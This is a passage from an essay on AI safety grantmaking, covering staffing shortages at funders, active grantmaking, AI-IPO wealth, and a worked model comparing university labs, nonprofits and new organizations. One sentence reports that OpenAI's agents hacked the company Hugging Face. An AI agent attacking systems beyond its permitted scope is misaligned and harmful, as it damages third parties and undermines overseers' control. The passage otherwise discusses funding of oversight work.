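Muehlhauser made a similar appeal in May 2026. He wrote that his team often hired fewer people than planned, and that an unfilled job usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. The team had closed its call for governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, though it would have preferred to do both.

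One reader, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe and could immediately name five organizations that could each use another $10 million, including Apollo, METR and MATS. The fund hires temporary recommenders, who study applications for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

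Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want more donors besides Coefficient Giving, or its extra spending may be useful but less useful than other grants. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to assess it. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time on the slower work of deciding what the field lacks and finding founders.

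Only the last two of his reasons for funding gaps support the claim of a staff shortage. More staff at Coefficient Giving wouldn't change the position of a group that wants more donors or whose plans aren't quite good enough. But the reader's five examples were all existing organizations, and giving more to a group that many people already know requires relatively little investigation. The shortage is more serious for neglected problems with no obvious recipient. A donor with no staff can probably do more good by expanding an established nonprofit than by trying to create a new one.

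The same reader questioned whom Coefficient Giving was willing to hire. An earlier exchange had suggested that it wanted people with about six years of experience, and the reader complained that broad appeals for help lead many capable people to waste time applying. Muehlhauser answered that he had hired several generalists straight from university who soon directed a lot of money. Another reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. A third thought that Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and that the funder should reflect publicly on such mistakes before attracting more of the field's talent.

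### Should funders design the projects themselves?

With an open call, the same person usually has to spot a gap, design a project and be suitable to lead it. Someone who sees an important problem but can't run an organization will probably be rejected, and a capable manager without an original idea may never apply. In active grantmaking, the funder spots the gap and designs the project, so applicants only have to be suitable to lead it.

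A critic who is developing a course for grantmakers thinks this moves the work to people who are already too busy and assumes that they know someone who could lead the project. The critic would prefer specialists to study the field and write project plans, so that funders only have to decide who can carry them out.

Two organizations are trying versions of this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps look for money and a leader, so the person with the idea doesn't have to run the project. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find and define problems that fall between existing groups. Both arrangements still require judging whether someone can do the work, which is the hardest part of choosing a founder.

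Grantmakers may also define a problem badly. Hazell says they have to know a little about many subjects and often rely on other people's judgment. He found active grantmaking one of the most rewarding parts of the job but also one of the hardest, because the tasks are vague and it is easy to make no progress. But he thinks a week spent on a subject nobody at the funder has examined can turn up exciting opportunities. That is plausible for a missing service or policy project, but a week is unlikely to be enough to tell whether a neglected theory of alignment is promising.

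A founder who depends on one funder may be slow to tell that funder its idea is wrong. It helps that Coefficient Giving is willing to reshape plans around founders and that Tailwind invites applicants to pitch something better. But applicants who want the money still have a reason to choose from the published list. If most of the field's new organizations start that way, they will share any mistakes in the funder's list.

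Another critic wants effective altruist funders to learn from mainstream foundations, which have spent much longer developing ways to choose individual grants. This advice applies however funders try to fill a research gap. Outside reviewers with research experience could catch some weak project plans before anyone recruits a founder.

### What does new AI wealth change?

AI companies are making many of their founders and employees very rich, and some plan to give much of the money away. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If only 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's table combined expect to give in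 2026.

Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is unclear from the pledges how much will go to alignment research or when.

Coefficient Giving cites expected donations as one reason to start organizations now. This reasoning is sound if the donations arrive on time and the new groups work on problems that matter. But it would also justify creating almost any organization that could spend a lot. A neglected problem that three people in a university lab could solve doesn't need a larger team just because donors have become richer.

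AI safety funding could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Several funders might therefore have to cut back at once, so having many donors would protect a nonprofit less than it seems. Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, since safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled.

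Stan raises a different concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, relies on philanthropy for such work. If more of that philanthropy comes from AI shares, these groups will have the most money when the companies are doing well, and may lose it when a struggling company is tempted to cut corners on safety.

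A funder can protect a new organization from a crash by paying for several years in advance, though this makes it harder to stop funding it if the founders turn out to be a poor choice. Established nonprofits may have reserves to fall back on, and a tenured professor's job is even more secure.

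## How do the routes compare in a worked example?

Funders explain their choices with few calculations that outsiders can check. The closest published models compare training programs and events. None compares a new organization with an existing group, but they show which assumptions such a comparison depends on.

### Earlier attempts to put numbers on the problem

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models of seven programs that bring people into safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three of them, and a companion piece covers the other four, which are for students. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to 2,000 hours of research done now by a scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a problem as relevant to safety as making models harder to fool.

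The modelers weight all other research against that standard. A professor's hour counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and a PhD student's counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are hidden flaws planted in an AI model, gets ten times the standard weight. The modelers then add up participants' weighted research over 60 years, with and without the program, and count the difference as the program's benefit.

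| What the money pays for | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
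| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist and the PhD student are included for comparison. In the models, both have ten times the average ability, work on trojans, and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. The scientist's year therefore starts at 100 quality-adjusted years (10 × 10), and adjustments for timing and productivity reduce it to 84. The scientist looks almost five times as cost-effective as the student, mostly because the models give students' time a low weight. If an hour of a student's time counted as half an hour of a scientist's, the two would be about equally cost-effective.

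The remarkable figure for the social event also depends on a guess. One reader who went through the code worked out that the figure relied on attendees' research becoming about 25% more relevant, and doubted that a single evening could do this. The modelers acknowledge that most inputs were quick guesses, and that results could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views of which research matters. CAIS wanted the models to inform its decisions but not to settle them.

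Later attempts are narrower. In 2024, Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp, which runs short team projects for newcomers, spends $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Arb traced 101 participants and found eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. The camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors had attended it. Arb also used the Long-Term Future Fund's grants database to estimate that supporting a researcher costs about $80,000 a year, compared with the $107,000 assumed earlier for an independent researcher.

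*GiveWell for AI safety* describes a roughly 20-hour attempt to compare nonprofits by cost-effectiveness. The search identified six groups that worked on the risks of superintelligence and wanted donations, but it did not produce a confident ranking of them.

GiveWell has modeled something closer to founding an organization, though for global poverty. GiveWell (2018) describes a $5.07 million grant to Evidence Action, an established nonprofit, to test promising programs that had no organization to expand them. About half the budget was for pilots and 30% for leadership and support. GiveWell's *A grant to Evidence Action Beta* estimates that the grant is roughly nine times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash, but calls the estimate highly uncertain.

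In GiveWell's model, 84% of the expected benefit came from a 20% chance that new charities would be much better than its existing favorites. A 50% chance that they would be about as good contributed only 16%, because the existing charities could probably still use more money. For an alignment funder, too, a new organization that is only as good as an established one adds little while the established one still has room to grow.

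### Three ways to spend $6 million

A much simpler model is enough to compare the routes:

Useful research = *p* × *m* × *q* × (*B* ÷ *k*) × (*T* − *d*) ÷ *T*

*B* is the budget and *k* is the full cost of a researcher-year, so *B* ÷ *k* is the number of researcher-years the money buys. *T* is the time horizon and *d* is the delay before research begins. *p* is the chance that the team is competent, *m* is the share of its work that stays focused on the gap, and *q* is its output per researcher-year relative to a typical nonprofit researcher's.

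Suppose a funder has $6 million to spend over three years on a problem that needs a team. It can fund several university labs, a new team at an established nonprofit, or a new organization. The example leaves out computing costs because they would be similar on each route.

| | University labs | New team in an established nonprofit | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per researcher-year (*k*) | $100,000 | $240,000 | $275,000 |
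| Researcher-years bought (*B* ÷ *k*) | 60 | 25 | 21.8 |
| Delay (*d*) | 12 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Chance of competence (*p*) | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Share of work on the gap (*m*) | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Relative output (*q*) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Useful researcher-years | 8.0 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

The costs and delays are the best-supported inputs. The costs combine real limits on overhead with assumed salaries, and the university figure is for a mix of PhD students and postdocs. The delays fall within the ranges given earlier for groups that have to recruit. The other three inputs are mostly assumptions. The 40% chance of success for a new organization is roughly in line with the records of investors and charity incubators, but those records measure different kinds of success. Nobody has measured how much of a lab's or nonprofit's work stays on the problem a funder had in mind.

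The university's result is the least stable of the three because it depends heavily on *q*. University labs come last, with 4.8 useful researcher-years, if *q* is 0.30, but first, with 11.2, if it is 0.70. Both values come from *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 model by a first-year university student, which uses decades-old data on Norwegian academics to put researchers' output at 0.30 in their first two years and 0.70 in the next two. A member of a forecasting group that the student had cited later pointed out two errors in other inputs. The student now endorses the model only as an illustration, so neither value of *q* deserves much trust.

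The formula also disadvantages universities by assuming that spending is spread evenly over the three years, so money spent during the delay buys no research. That is reasonable for a new organization that pays its founders while they recruit, but a university doesn't pay a student who hasn't arrived, and the lab can often spend the money later. If the funder counts that later work in full, the university total rises to 12.

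### How good would the new organization have to be?

With the other inputs unchanged, the new organization matches the university labs if its chance of being competent is 61%, and the established nonprofit if that chance is 80%. If the chance stays at 40%, its researchers have to produce about 1.5 times the assumed output to match the labs and twice the assumed output to match the nonprofit.

A ready founding team makes it much easier for a new organization to match the nonprofit. If research can begin after six months instead of 12, the organization needs a 64% chance of success. A funder who knows the founders well might reasonably put their chance at 60%, and they would then need to produce only 7% more per researcher. Founders who arrive with a research plan and early results, as those of Timaeus did, could plausibly do that.

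The comparison also depends on whether the nonprofit wants the project. If its managers move the team to other problems and only 40% of the work stays on the gap, instead of 80%, its total falls from 10.5 to 5.25, nearly the same as the new organization's. A funder can estimate this share by asking what the managers would do with unrestricted money. If they would spend none of it on the gap, 80% is probably too high unless the grant agreement protects the team from reassignment.

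An unlikely but very large success could also justify a new organization, as in GiveWell's model. Suppose that a quarter of competent new organizations find an approach that makes their researchers five times as productive. Average output among the competent ones is then twice the nonprofit's, which is just enough to close the gap. The overall chance of finding such an approach is only one in ten, but the founders would need a reason to think a team inside the nonprofit couldn't find it too.

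### Ten years instead of three

The initial delay matters less over a longer horizon. Spending $20 million over ten years, still at $2 million a year, buys 36 useful researcher-years at universities, 43 at the nonprofit and 24 at the new organization. The new organization's break-even chance against the nonprofit falls only from 80% to 73%, because delay is not its main disadvantage.

If research loses 20% of its value each year, as in the CAIS models, the threshold goes back up to 76%. CAIS justifies that rate partly by arguing that early work attracts other researchers to a young field. People who think the best safety research needs more advanced models might prefer later work, in which case a slow start would do little harm or even help.

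Over ten years, a funder would also learn whether a team is competent. Suppose it can tell after three years, and moves the remaining $14 million to another established nonprofit if the team is weak. Starting with the new organization then yields 41 useful researcher-years on average, compared with 52 for starting with the established nonprofit. That is 79% as much, up from 55% without the option to switch. The new organization's break-even chance is still about 76%, because the funder can also stop paying a weak team at the established nonprofit.

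### A theory problem for three people

Some theory problems have useful work for only a few people. If the limit is three, a funder can buy at most nine useful researcher-years over three years, so most of the $6 million is better spent on something else.

Suppose three suitable theorists are available and would work equally well anywhere. Then *q* is 1 on every route and research begins after four months. The university employs them as postdocs, at a cost of $105,000 each per year. A new organization this small would use a fiscal sponsor, which lowers its cost to about $227,000 per researcher-year, including a desk. Its founders also have much less to build, so their assumed chance of competence rises from 40% to 60%.

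| Route | Cost over three years | Useful researcher-years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | $0.9 million | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Team in an established nonprofit | $2.2 million | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| New organization with a sponsor | $2.0 million | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The new organization now roughly equals the nonprofit, and needs only a 62% chance of being competent to match it exactly. The university gives the best value for money even if half the work drifts to other subjects. If the professor already works on the problem and 80% of the work stays on it, the university's total rises to 5.1, the highest of the three. But the university estimate assumes that the theorists will accept a postdoc's salary, which senior people with other offers may not.

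### What would change the totals

The totals leave out the people that a university trains. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the median answer from 50 people with experience in AI alignment valued one more trained researcher at $125,000. The answers varied widely, and the question was about a typical graduate of a training program, not the last person admitted. If the $6 million produced ten additional researchers at universities, they would be worth $1.25 million by that estimate. That $1.25 million would buy 2.2 useful researcher-years at the established nonprofit. Adding them would raise the university's total from 8.0 to 10.2, almost level with the nonprofit's.

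Legitimacy also favors universities, mostly on problems that reviewers don't yet recognize, but it is harder to price.

A bad organization can also do harm, but the formula counts a failure as zero. Suppose each failed organization sets the field back by a fifth of the work a competent one would have done, perhaps by misleading other researchers. The new organization's total then falls from 5.2 to 3.7. Readers of the 2026 model also objected that it left out possible harm from safety research, a risk that exists on every route.

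The CAIS models subtract what people would have done without a program, but the route comparison doesn't. If half of a new organization's staff would otherwise have done equally useful alignment research, its contribution is half of the research it produces. The same adjustment applies to the other routes, although a university that recruits students from outside the field probably displaces less work.

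Founders are the hardest people to account for, because they might have done more good elsewhere. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that many recent hires at large safety groups would achieve more by founding or joining organizations that train and recruit others. If so, the table leaves out the good that such people could do if they weren't working at established nonprofits. By the same argument, a capable founder who starts a small research group may be giving up a chance to bring many more researchers into the field.
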